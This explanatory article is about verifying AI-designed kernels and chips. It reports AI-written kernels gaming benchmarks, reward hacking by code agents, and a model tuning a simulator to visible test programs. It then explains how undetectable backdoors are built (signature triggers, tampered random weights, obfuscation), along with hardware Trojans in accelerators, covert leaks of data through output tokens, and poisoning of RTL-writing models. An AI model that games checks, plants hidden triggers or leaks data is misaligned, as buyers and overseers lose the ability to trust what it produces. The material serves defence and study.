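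Engineers can catch some false speedups with a simple calculation. A kernel normally has to read its input from memory and write its output back, so dividing the amount of data by the most the chip can move per second gives a minimum running time. A kernel that finishes sooner is probably skipping work. This check would not have exposed a gain as small as Policy12's.

### How kernel benchmarks have changed

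Sakana's researchers later examined KernelBench, the public set of tasks they had used. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 of its tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. They flagged more than 80 of these tasks as flawed, most of them because a language model judged the reference version inefficient. When they removed the flagged tasks, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times.

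Two examples show how a correct kernel can still have a misleading score. One task includes a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list here always contains a single number, so the softmax always gives 1. The AI-written kernel used that constant and ran 124 times faster than the reference. In the other task, the reference multiplies by a full matrix even though every entry off the diagonal is zero. The AI-written kernel skipped the zeros and ran 51 times faster.

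Any competent programmer would skip those zeros. The kernel is better for skipping them, but being 51 times faster than a wasteful program is little evidence of how it compares with good human work. Buyers should therefore ask what a speedup is measured against. OpenAI compared its AI-written Jalapeño kernels with versions by human experts, which is a much harder test.

Lange and colleagues also excluded tasks whose correct answers all lie within 0.01 of zero, because a kernel that returns only zeros would pass a checker that allows errors of that size. For a similar reason, they excluded tasks whose output barely changes with the input.

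Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting values and measures its speed in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, which neural networks need for training, whereas KernelBench covers only the forward pass. On the new tasks, the best forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, with smaller gains for backward kernels.

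The system had optimised each of those kernels for speed at a single input size. For two simple operations, the speed advantage shrank at other sizes, but it held up for a more complex block from an image-recognition network.

The team also had language models review kernels before running them. The reviewers judged compilation errors correctly 82% of the time, memory errors 80% and numerical errors 73%. Filtering out bad candidates this way saves time, but the reviewers are not accurate enough to replace running the kernel.

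Other researchers have since screened Sakana's original archive again. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems and used a detector to check for gaming and for kernels that only called existing PyTorch functions. If the detector rejected a kernel, the researchers tried the next fastest, until one passed or none remained. Starting with the fastest makes sense because a kernel that skips work tends to rank among the fastest. The researchers did not run Sakana's kernels themselves, so a kernel that passed could still contain an error.

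*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports thousands of runs across three frontier models. In these runs, the agents optimise against one measurement while the researchers also score the code on realistic tasks that the agents cannot see. If the visible score keeps rising while the hidden one stays flat, the agent is probably exploiting a flaw in the test. This check works only if the hidden tasks do not share that flaw.

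### Real performance under narrow conditions

A performance figure can be accurate and still mislead people who use the design elsewhere. In the classic example, from 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring engineers can reprogram. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by setting its output high for one and low for the other.

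Thompson's program loaded each candidate circuit onto a real FPGA, fed it both tones, scored the output and bred new candidates from the best ones. The candidates could use 100 logic cells but no clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the signals. After several thousand generations, the evolved circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing them at constant values. Many made no difference, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed a few cells that had no wired path to the output. These cells probably affected the others through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer reading the wiring diagram would have deleted them as unused.

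The evolved circuit depended on physical details of the particular chip. It did not work reliably on other chips of the same type, or at temperatures outside the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved. The test result was correct, since the circuit did distinguish the tones on that chip, but the selection process did not favour circuits that would also work elsewhere. In later experiments, Thompson scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures to favour circuits that worked more widely.

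Ordinary digital design prevents most of this behaviour. Engineers build from standard gates whose properties the manufacturer has measured, use a clock, and check timing across a range of voltages and temperatures. An AI system that writes RTL for this process has little opportunity to exploit stray coupling between cells. Thompson's result applies more closely to the wireless circuits, where the search determines the shape of the metal, and is a good reason to measure them on more than one manufactured chip.

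The measured performance of a digital design can still depend on the programs in the test. On the standard benchmark programs that Gupta and colleagues used, Mockingjay made a single-core processor with prefetching 7% faster than LRU did. On recordings of Google's data-centre programs, it made a four-core processor with prefetching 9.5% slower than LRU did. People designed Mockingjay, and nobody had gamed the benchmark. A data-centre operator who trusted the first figure would still have done better with LRU, the simplest policy.

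Cui and colleagues found that gains can also depend on the manufacturing process. They asked a model to shorten a processor's slowest chain of logic, which limits its clock speed. Using timing estimates for an older, openly documented 130-nanometre process, the model raised the clock speed from about 47 to 95 megahertz. Even with 3% less work done per cycle, the processor was almost twice as fast.

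The researchers then ran the same designs through the tools for a commercial 16-nanometre process, without showing the model the results. The first change improved the slowest path by about 70%, but none of the later ones helped. They could not optimise for the newer process directly because its details are confidential and they were using a public AI model. A company that designs a chip with an outside AI system could face the same restriction.

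Another experiment by Cui and colleagues shows a model fitting its work to the test. They asked it to adjust a simulator until the simulator's timing matched that of a real processor design. The average error fell to within 3% on the 36 programs the model could use, and to just under 7% on programs it could not see. In one late attempt, the model added a threshold that it described as calibrated to the inner loop of one visible program, and the match for one hidden program became much worse.

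### How many tests does a rare fault need?

Even fair tests under realistic conditions can miss a rare fault. The limit of about 3/n on the failure rate p, given earlier for a design that passes n random tests, comes from setting the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a design passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand passed tests give a bound of 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

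GSM8K, the set of maths problems that SemiAnalysis used to check models on Jalapeño, has 1,319 test questions. If a model answers 95% of them correctly, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,319) ≈ 0.012

The margin of error is therefore about 1.2 percentage points either way. A hardware fault that made one answer in 200 wrong would lower the score by about half a point, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

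Now suppose the fault spoils one answer in 10,000. The chance that it affects any of the 1,319 questions is 1 − 0.9999^1,319, or about 12%. In the other 88% of runs, the results contain no trace of the fault. Even when it spoils an answer, the score usually moves by less than a tenth of a point. At that rate, a service that answered 100 million requests a day would give about 10,000 spoiled answers daily.

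Engineers can do better by comparing the two chips' answers to each question instead of their total scores. This removes most of the chance variation, but small rounding differences can also change an answer, so someone has to investigate each mismatch. Engineers would need about 30,000 questions, nearly 23 times as many as GSM8K contains, to have a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled answer. Repeating the same questions may not help, because a fault that depends on particular numbers will leave the same questions unaffected each time.

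The maths benchmark GSM8K is better at detecting frequent, large arithmetic errors than tiny ones. A model that uses 5 billion of its parameters for each token performs roughly a trillion multiplications to write a 200-token answer. If the multiplier were badly wrong even once in a million operations, every answer would contain about a million errors, and the score would probably collapse. But a tiny error in one multiplication often disappears when the chip adds the result to thousands of others. Testing the multiplier directly can reveal errors that don't change the score.

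The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Bun's port passed more than 1.3 million checks and still contained at least 19 faults. The rule didn't apply there, because the developers had chosen the checks and users' projects differed from them.

The rule also assumes that nobody selected the design for passing those tests. ArchAgent v2 evaluated more than 12,000 candidates in one stage of its search. If a search tried 12,000 designs, each with its own fault that appears at a rate of 3/n, and discarded any that failed one of the same n tests, about 5%, or 600, would pass by luck. Those 600 would have perfect records but be no more reliable than the discarded designs. If engineers then ran n new random tests on each of the 600, about 570 would fail at least one.

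Picking the fastest of many designs inflates its speed figure in a similar way. If 12,000 designs were equally fast and each measurement had a typical random error of 1%, the best of them would appear nearly 4% faster than average. Measuring the winner again on fresh tests removes most of this inflation. Fresh random tests are much less useful for finding a flaw that someone has deliberately tied to a trigger the tests will almost never contain.

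## Could a design pass every test and still hide a backdoor?

Yes, because an attacker can make a trigger so rare that no feasible number of tests would include it. Cryptographers have proved that someone who sees only a design's inputs and outputs may have no practical way to find it. Hiding a backdoor from people who can read the design is harder, and the proofs that it can be done depend on more conditions.

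### How rare does a trigger have to be?

The rule of three bounds a design's failure rate only for inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time, so a buyer cannot use the trigger's natural frequency to estimate how often the backdoor will act.

Suppose a backdoor acts when k bits of the input match a secret pattern. A random input matches with probability 2^−k, so a tester needs about 2^k random inputs on average to trigger it.

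| Trigger length | Average number of random tests | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 17 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

A tester with a million machines of that speed could find the 64-bit trigger in about five hours. But each extra bit doubles the tester's work and adds very little to the attacker's, so the attacker would use a longer trigger. Simulators also run far fewer than a billion tests a second.

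Choosing the tests cleverly does not help if the attacker picked the backdoor's trigger pattern at random. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple backdoor that checks whether n bits computed from the input match the pattern. Any input the tester tries has a 2^−n chance of setting off the backdoor.

The trigger in a circuit can be something other than an input pattern. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes triggers that activate when several internal signals take particular values at once, or after a sequence of events over many clock cycles. *DETERRENT* (2022) considers a circuit with 150 signals that rarely change. If the trigger uses four of them, a defender has about 20 million combinations to check; if it uses eight, about 5 trillion. For each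 combination, the defender also has to find an input that sets all the signals at once.

A trigger can even be a simple clock. A 56-bit counter that goes up a billion times a second reaches its limit after 2.3 years, long after the buyer has finished testing.

Some published Trojans are much easier to trigger. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) includes one that activates when the first half of a byte mirrors the second half. The pattern is labeled rare in the code, but one in 16 random bytes matches it. A test method that catches Trojans like this one may be useless against one with a 128-bit trigger.

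### A trigger that only its owner can find

If an attacker uses a fixed secret pattern, anyone who reads the design may find it, and anyone who sees a triggered input can copy the pattern into other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid both problems by using a digital signature.

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign a message, which means computing a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. The backdoor works as follows:

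1. The attacker generates both keys and puts only the public key into the design.
2. The design treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, the design gives its normal output.
4. If the signature is valid, the design gives whatever output the message asks for.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company adds a backdoor and sells its customers small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval. The bank can test the model on as many past applications as it likes, but none of them will contain a valid signature.

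A testing program that could find an input on which the backdoored and honest models differ could also forge a signature, because any such input must contain a valid one. So if forging signatures is infeasible, finding such an input is infeasible too.

Someone who reads the design may recognise the signature check and conclude that the design has a backdoor, but they still cannot trigger it. An engineer who records an input that triggers the backdoor can replay it as evidence, but can't use it to make a new one.

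The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but all cryptographic protocols depend on them, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. A buyer who trusts online banking already makes this assumption.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers. The backdoor's main drawback was the computation needed to check signatures, which a buyer might notice as a delay or extra power use.

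An attacker could add the same check to a program or circuit, not just a neural network, as long as its inputs have room for a signature. A prompt sent to an inference chip is long enough. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers receives only 64 bits at a time, too few for a secure signature, but a circuit with memory could collect a signature over many multiplications.

### Can a backdoor also hide from people who read the design?

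Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if nobody can feasibly detect it by querying the design, and white-box undetectable if nobody can feasibly detect it even with a full description of the design. Their backdoor based on digital signatures meets only the first standard.

They meet the second for a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes

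φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. Training never changes g or b. It only decides how much weight each unit has in a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the network's answer.

An honest trainer draws g from the normal distribution. A dishonest one picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, ignoring whole turns:

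φ(x + s) ≈ cos(2π(g·x + b) + π) = −φ(x)

Triggering the backdoor changes the sign of every unit, which flips the network's answer. Telling the tampered weights from normal ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also use to design encryption that should resist quantum computers. Inspecting all the weights and training data, and even verifying that the trainer ran the right algorithm, won't reveal the backdoor to the buyer, because the trainer tampered only with the random numbers.

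This result has three limitations. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might destroy a pattern hidden in the starting weights. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get s. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider can fool this kind of network at least as effectively without knowing s, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage.

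Bogdanov and colleagues have a stronger result for some deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. Their backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which nobody else can feasibly do. It does not let the owner choose the output.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend white-box undetectability to ordinary image classifiers that are already trained. They add random noise to the weights to hide the changes that create the backdoor, and prove that a detector cannot feasibly tell the backdoored model from a clean one with the same sort of noise. The backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, so a buyer who knew the original model's accuracy might become suspicious.

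These white-box backdoors all hide in numbers that are random or have random noise added. A multiplier's gates are not random, and changing a few would usually break it. So the results matter more for the AI models that run on a chip than for the chip's circuits.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues study suppliers who obfuscate their networks, rewriting them to do the same job while hiding how they work. An honest supplier might do this to protect trade secrets. The method converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest supplier adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

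The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A backdoored circuit does not give the same outputs as a clean one, so the proof needs an intermediate step. In outline:

1. Take a generator that stretches a short password into a string twice as long that looks random.
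2. Add a check to the clean circuit that acts only if the input contains a password that generates a certain stored string.
3. If the stored string is truly random, almost certainly no password generates it. The check can never act, so the circuit still computes the same function, and obfuscation hides whether the check is there.
4. Now replace the stored string with one that a real password generates. Nobody can feasibly tell the two strings apart, so nobody can tell the dead check from a working backdoor.

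The guarantee holds only if honest suppliers obfuscate their designs in the same way. Otherwise the obfuscation would be a warning sign. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as so inefficient that it is far from practical. A company that wants an unexplained chip for its speed is unlikely to receive a fully obfuscated one, because the obfuscation would probably slow the chip far more than the design had sped it up.

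Hiding a backdoor in obfuscated code is cruder but more plausible. The researcher Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that such code would look like a long, ugly jumble but still work. He thought it might look suspicious but would give a malicious supplier plausible deniability. Many honest designs that nobody can explain would also fit his description, so a buyer who routinely accepts them can no longer treat unreadable logic as a reason for suspicion.

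### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the safety of advanced AI, and they define the task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

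1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from an agreed class, along with the probabilities of the different inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* according to those probabilities.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*. The defender can read the whole function and must decide which pair it is.

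The random trigger is essential. Suppose the class contains only functions that return yes for exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose the f that returns yes for x*, then choose an f* that returns yes for a different input. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one yes and an input for which it returns no, so the defender could only guess.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class's functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which, for every possible pattern of answers, the class contains a function that produces it.

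The defender wins by comparing the suspect function's answer on an input with what a more typical function would answer. They collect the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs, use them to predict its answer on the input being checked, and repeat this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, they reject the input. The samples have to be small enough that most of them contain none of the inputs where the attacker changed the function's answer.

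For neural networks, the VC dimension is close to the number of parameters, according to *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's plainer account of the work. For a class of circuits, the number of bits needed to specify one member gives a rough upper limit. Specifying a circuit with a billion gates and no memory takes about 64 bits per gate, or 64 billion bits. A 64-bit trigger changes a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of inputs. Multiplying that fraction by 64 billion gives about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win.

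That strategy can take exponential time, so defenders need a faster one in practice. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from random examples. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions.

Sometimes the defender can do better by looking at how the function reached its answer. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no checks on the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the chance of reaching a given leaf halves with each check on the way. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million needs more than 30 checks. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs must use a long series of checks to single them out, so the defender can count the checks and reject any input that needs too many.

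If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence against backdoors works for all circuits of practical size. In the proof, the honest function gives answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker reverses the function's answer on one trigger input, x*, and obfuscates the altered circuit. Even with the circuit and the exact trigger, the defender cannot work out the right answer for x*.

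This counterexample differs from most of what an inference chip does because the defender in the game has no trusted copy of f to consult. A chip buyer often has one, such as a slower multiplier that can check the chip's multiplications, but running it on every input would cancel the benefit of the faster chip.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a fast defence exists for shallow circuits, in which signals pass through only a few gates in sequence. This matters for chips because designers can build fast adders and multipliers as shallow circuits.

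One of their examples should worry engineers who look for hardware Trojans by searching for rarely active signals. The correct function checks whether the last two bits are both 1. Thomas Read found a longer formula that gives a different answer on exactly one input, even though every gate in it receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time when the inputs are random. With 64 input bits, only one of the 2^64 possible inputs would trigger the wrong answer, but none of the formula's signals would be rarely active. A formal equivalence check should still expose the difference, because the formula is small and the correct function is known.

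### Accepting a fast function from an untrusted AI

The ARC result rules out a fast general defence by a defender working alone. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a defender who has help from a much more powerful AI that may be hostile. The defender has a trusted function g but can query it only before deployment. The AI provides a replacement, f, which it claims is identical to g. A wrong answer would be catastrophic on one input, x*, which is chosen at random and unknown to the defender.

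Before deployment, the person can read f, query g and question the AI. After that, they must decide for each input whether to accept f's answer or flag the input. They may flag no more than 1% of inputs if the AI has been honest and f is correct, but they must flag x* if f gets it wrong. By the theorem, the person can succeed with probability above 98% when the inputs are long enough. The theorem covers any class of functions of limited size that a computer can evaluate quickly, including the circuits for which ARC's defender had no fast method.

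The proof treats inputs of n bits and functions that n² bits can specify:

1. The person queries g on n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of all functions in the class that match every answer.
2. A function that differs from g on at least 1/n of inputs passes all these tests with probability of at most (1 − 1/n)^(n³), or about e^(−n²). There are only 2^(n²) functions in the class, so almost certainly none of these bad ones is in B.
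3. Every function in B therefore agrees with g on nearly all inputs. It follows that, on all but a fraction 100/n of inputs, at least 99% of the functions in B give g's answer.
4. For each new input, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the functions in B agree with f. If it cannot, the person flags the input.

If f is wrong on x*, then almost certainly at most 1% of the functions in B agree with it there, so the AI would have to prove a false statement. The proofs are interactive, which means the person asks unpredictable questions that a dishonest prover would almost certainly fail. The person never has to list the functions in B or understand f.

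This is possible only because the AI in the theorem has unlimited computing power. The last part of the argument keeps false alarms to 1% only if n is at least 10,000. With n at 10,000, the person would make a trillion queries to g, which a fast computer might manage. But the class would contain up to 2^100,000,000 functions, and no real computer could count how many of them are in B.

The post acknowledges this problem and two others. The AI has to supply a proof for every input during deployment, which would be hopeless for a chip that handles billions of operations a second. The AI also can't be allowed to choose x*, because it might pick one of the few inputs on which many functions in B are wrong, and truthfully prove that they agree with f.

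It is reasonable to model a critical input from the outside world as having a random location, but this model fits a malicious chip designer poorly, because the designer can plan the trigger and the circuit together. ARC's positive results also depend on a random trigger.

### What the theorems leave open for real designs

The signature result applies most directly to real chips and programs. It works for any function with long enough inputs, uses widely available cryptography and needs no unusual assumptions. So a buyer who suspects the designer cannot rule out a backdoor by testing inputs and outputs, however many tests they run.

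Unlike testing, formal verification doesn't depend on the trigger happening to occur, as *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes. If an engineer compared a circuit containing a signature-based backdoor with a correct one, a sound equivalence checker could not pass it, because the two circuits differ. But the checker probably couldn't find an input on which they differ, since that would require forging a signature, so it would most likely run out of time. Checks on large circuits without backdoors can also time out, so an engineer who waives an unfinished check might let in a backdoor.

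The theorems also deal with wrong outputs, but some Trojans never change the circuit's function. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* points out that many can escape functional tests for this reason. A circuit might reveal a secret key through small changes in its power use while every output stays correct. A defender who won ARC's game every time would still miss this leak.

None of these results gives the probability that a particular AI-designed chip contains a backdoor. The impossibility proofs show that an attacker could build one that defeats every fast detector, but not that an optimiser searching for a faster circuit would produce one. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being hard to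 reverse-engineer. The same is probably true of circuits that an AI system has heavily optimised.

They also note that a real defender may have information that the defender in the game lacks. For example, someone with the secret key used to build their obfuscated backdoor could easily detect it. A chip buyer could similarly ask for the earlier versions of the design, the changes between them and the score that each change improved. Any block of logic added without improving a score would be an obvious place to start looking. But a malicious designer could falsify these records, so they are most useful when the buyer runs the design search on its own computers.

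## What could a backdoor in an inference chip do, and who could put it there?

Almost everything of value in an AI service passes through its inference chips. They load the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), receive every prompt and compute every answer. The operator can encrypt all of this in storage and on the network, but the chips normally have to work on decrypted data.

An attacker can also reach an inference chip more easily than most chips. If the chip runs a public chatbot, the attacker may need only an account, because they can send the trigger in a prompt and receive stolen data in the answer. A backdoor in a missile's electronics is harder to use because the attacker must find a way to deliver the trigger.

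### Four kinds of harm

The most direct harm is a wrong answer at a moment the attacker chooses. A coding assistant might write a program with a security hole, or a system that screens payments might approve a fraudulent one. This is hard to do from inside a chip because its circuits mostly multiply and add long lists of numbers, and nothing marks which numbers belong to a payment. A crude Trojan could corrupt calculations at random, but that would usually produce nonsense or an error too small to matter. Benchmark scores would fall if the Trojan acted often, but not if it waited for a rare trigger.

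A chip could also leak weights or user data. This is usually easier to build than a backdoor that changes values, because sending extra information disturbs nothing else, while a changed value can cause visible failures elsewhere. How much an attacker could steal depends on how the data gets out. Suppose the chip hid one stolen bit in each token of its answers. A customer who receives 50 tokens a second would collect a 256-bit encryption key in about five seconds. The same customer would need about 300 years to collect a model with 120 billion parameters stored at four bits each, which is 480 billion bits. Even an attacker who intercepted every token from a chip as fast as Jalapeño, which peaks at about 60,000 tokens a second on GPT-OSS, would need three months. Keys, passwords and other people's prompts are therefore more exposed than the weights, unless the attacker has a faster way to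 get data out.

A backdoor could leak data without making any answer worse, so a performance test would reveal the leak only if it noticeably slowed the chip or increased its power use. For example, OpenAI's simulator predicts the Jalapeño chip's speed to within 5%, so a leak that slowed the chip by 1% would fall within that error.

Some chips generate encryption keys, for instance to protect weights in memory or traffic to other chips. A backdoor could make those keys easier to guess. If it reduced their randomness from 128 bits to 32, an attacker who knew about it and could test a billion keys a second could try all 4.3 billion possible keys in a few seconds. The chip would still encrypt and decrypt correctly at full speed, so performance tests would not reveal the backdoor.

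Finally, a backdoor could shut the chip down on command. The chip would perform normally in every earlier test, so the shutdown would be the first sign of a problem. Data centres usually cope with failures by moving work to spare machines, but that doesn't help if the spares contain the same circuit and receive the same command.

### A Trojan that changes the model as it loads

Two research groups have found ways for a hardware Trojan to produce a chosen wrong answer, even though the chip's circuits cannot interpret the data they process. In both attacks, the AI model detects the trigger, so the Trojan can be very small.

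In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a Trojan to a commercial accelerator design from the chip company Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA. When the accelerator loads one particular model, the Trojan replaces a few of the model's parameters with values that the attacker has prepared, and the accelerator runs a backdoored version. The stored copy of the model does not change, so scanning it for backdoors or checking its cryptographic fingerprint does not reveal the backdoor.

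The team tested the Trojan on VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network they had trained to read traffic signs. They wanted the system to mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign whenever a pattern covered 6.25% of the picture. With 30 parameters replaced, the backdoor worked 78% of the time. Replacing more raised the success rate to about 83%, where it levelled off.

On ordinary pictures, the backdoored model was right about 94% of the time, the same as the original model on that accelerator. The original had scored 97.4% before the team converted it to the lower-precision numbers the accelerator uses. An owner who expects to lose a few points in that conversion would see nothing unusual. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger but added no clock cycles, so a speed test would not have exposed it either.

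The attacker needs access to the chip twice, first to insert the Trojan before or during manufacture, when nobody may know which models the chip will run. After deployment, the attacker must obtain the model, calculate the replacement parameters and load them into the chip. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest that someone could do this during a routine inspection or through a remote update. In a data centre, it would probably take an insider or a compromised software update. The Trojan activates only for the exact model it was programmed for, so updating the model would disable it, at least until the attacker reprogrammed it.

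Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on the FPGA, but they expect it to work on custom chips too, and say Google's TPU has a similar architecture. They think states and multinational companies could carry it out.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

The second attack needs no access after deployment. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker alters the model slightly so that up to three of its neurons, the units that each compute one number, produce unusually high values when the trigger is in the picture. The model still classifies that picture correctly, but a Trojan in the chip detects the high values and changes the final result to the class the attacker wants.

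The trigger was a square of three by three pixels. The table gives results for the simplest version, which uses a single neuron. The team used LeNet, a small network, for the handwritten digits and VGG-16 for the rest.

| Images | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of the altered model | Triggered images given the attacker's class, without the Trojan | With the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
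| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.9% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 94.7% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.9% | 92.7% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 71.6% | 69.3% | 0.1% | 100% |

Results were similar on another common network, ResNet-18. A version that used three neurons in different layers succeeded on 93 to 100% of triggered images.

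Two scanners that look for tampered models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes a model give a wrong answer, but here the model on its own gives the right answer. Both scanners also missed the ordinary software backdoor that the team used for comparison, which makes this result weaker evidence that the chip backdoor is unusually hard to detect.

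Two other tools, which examine a model's internal values to pick out triggered images, provide better evidence that splitting the backdoor helps to hide it. One caught every triggered image from the ordinary backdoor, and the other caught between 81% and almost all of them, depending on the network and images. Neither did better than guessing on the split backdoor. Retraining the model did not remove the backdoor either. The single-neuron version still worked every time, even after the defender retrained the model on examples containing the trigger. The model already classified those examples correctly, so retraining had no errors to correct.

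The Trojan's circuits occupy at most 100 square micrometres in a 45-nanometre process, or 0.1% of the smallest accelerator in the study. Their size does not depend on the size of the chip, so on an 800-square-millimetre data-centre processor they would take up about one eight-millionth of the area. They increased power use by 0.05% or less on two of the accelerators. On the third, a very compact design, the increase was 1.1 to 3.4%, which a careful measurement might detect.

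Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan undetectable in hardware, but they tried no hardware detection methods. They calculated its size with commercial design software and did not manufacture a chip. They argue that hardware detection would fail because a tester is very unlikely to produce the rare internal values that activate the Trojan, and because normal variation between manufactured chips would mask its size and power use.

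They also limit their claims to custom chips for devices such as cars and sensors, not the general-purpose processors used in data centres. Their attacker is a manufacturer that receives the customer's model and can alter it. The manufacturer can't do this if a company loads its own weights into chips in its own data centre. But if the company downloads a model from a public repository, the attacker could have altered it beforehand.

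Both attacks target image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so the attacker only has to make the classifier choose a particular label. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Changing a single "no" to "yes" might be about as easy as changing a label, but producing a convincing program with a hidden flaw would probably be harder. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, says in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that he expects the method of detecting a trigger to carry over to language models. His group is still working on it.

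### A supplier or an insider

A modern chip may contain dozens of blocks from outside suppliers, and thousands of engineers may have access to some part of it before it is finished. Warnecke and colleagues write that the attacker could be the designer, a supplier of blocks, the factory or someone who intercepts the design files, and they think one of these is often enough to insert a backdoor. Even a company that designs its own chip, as OpenAI did, depends on partners to turn the design into silicon.

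The two demonstrations show that someone with this access could add a small working Trojan, but not that anyone has done so in a commercial inference chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents in AI accelerators, though they cite reports of backdoors in other hardware, including FPGAs for military use. Such reports can be hard to interpret, because a hidden way into a chip may be a debugging function that the manufacturer forgot to remove.

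Unexplained designs would help a dishonest engineer more than a dishonest factory. In a conventional design, colleagues may ask what an extra block is for. If an AI system produced the design and nobody can explain its parts, the engineer can say that the block came from the AI. The company could test that claim by keeping a protected copy of the AI's original output and comparing the design with it.

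A factory gains less from the lack of an explanation, because inspectors can check whether it added anything by comparing the manufactured chip with the layout it received, even if nobody understands that layout. But the comparison is difficult and expensive, since they have to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope.

### Someone who poisons the design tool

An attacker could also target the AI system that writes the design. Language models learn to write RTL from large collections of code, much of it from public websites where anyone can publish. Through data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to that collection, an attacker could teach the model to insert a backdoor whenever an unsuspecting engineer includes a certain word in a prompt.

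Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *RTL-Breaker*, showed that this works on a small scale. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on RTL in which 4 to 5% of the examples were poisoned. For triggers, they looked for words that are rare in ordinary RTL code, which included "secure" and "robust". An engineer who wants a dependable design might well use either word.

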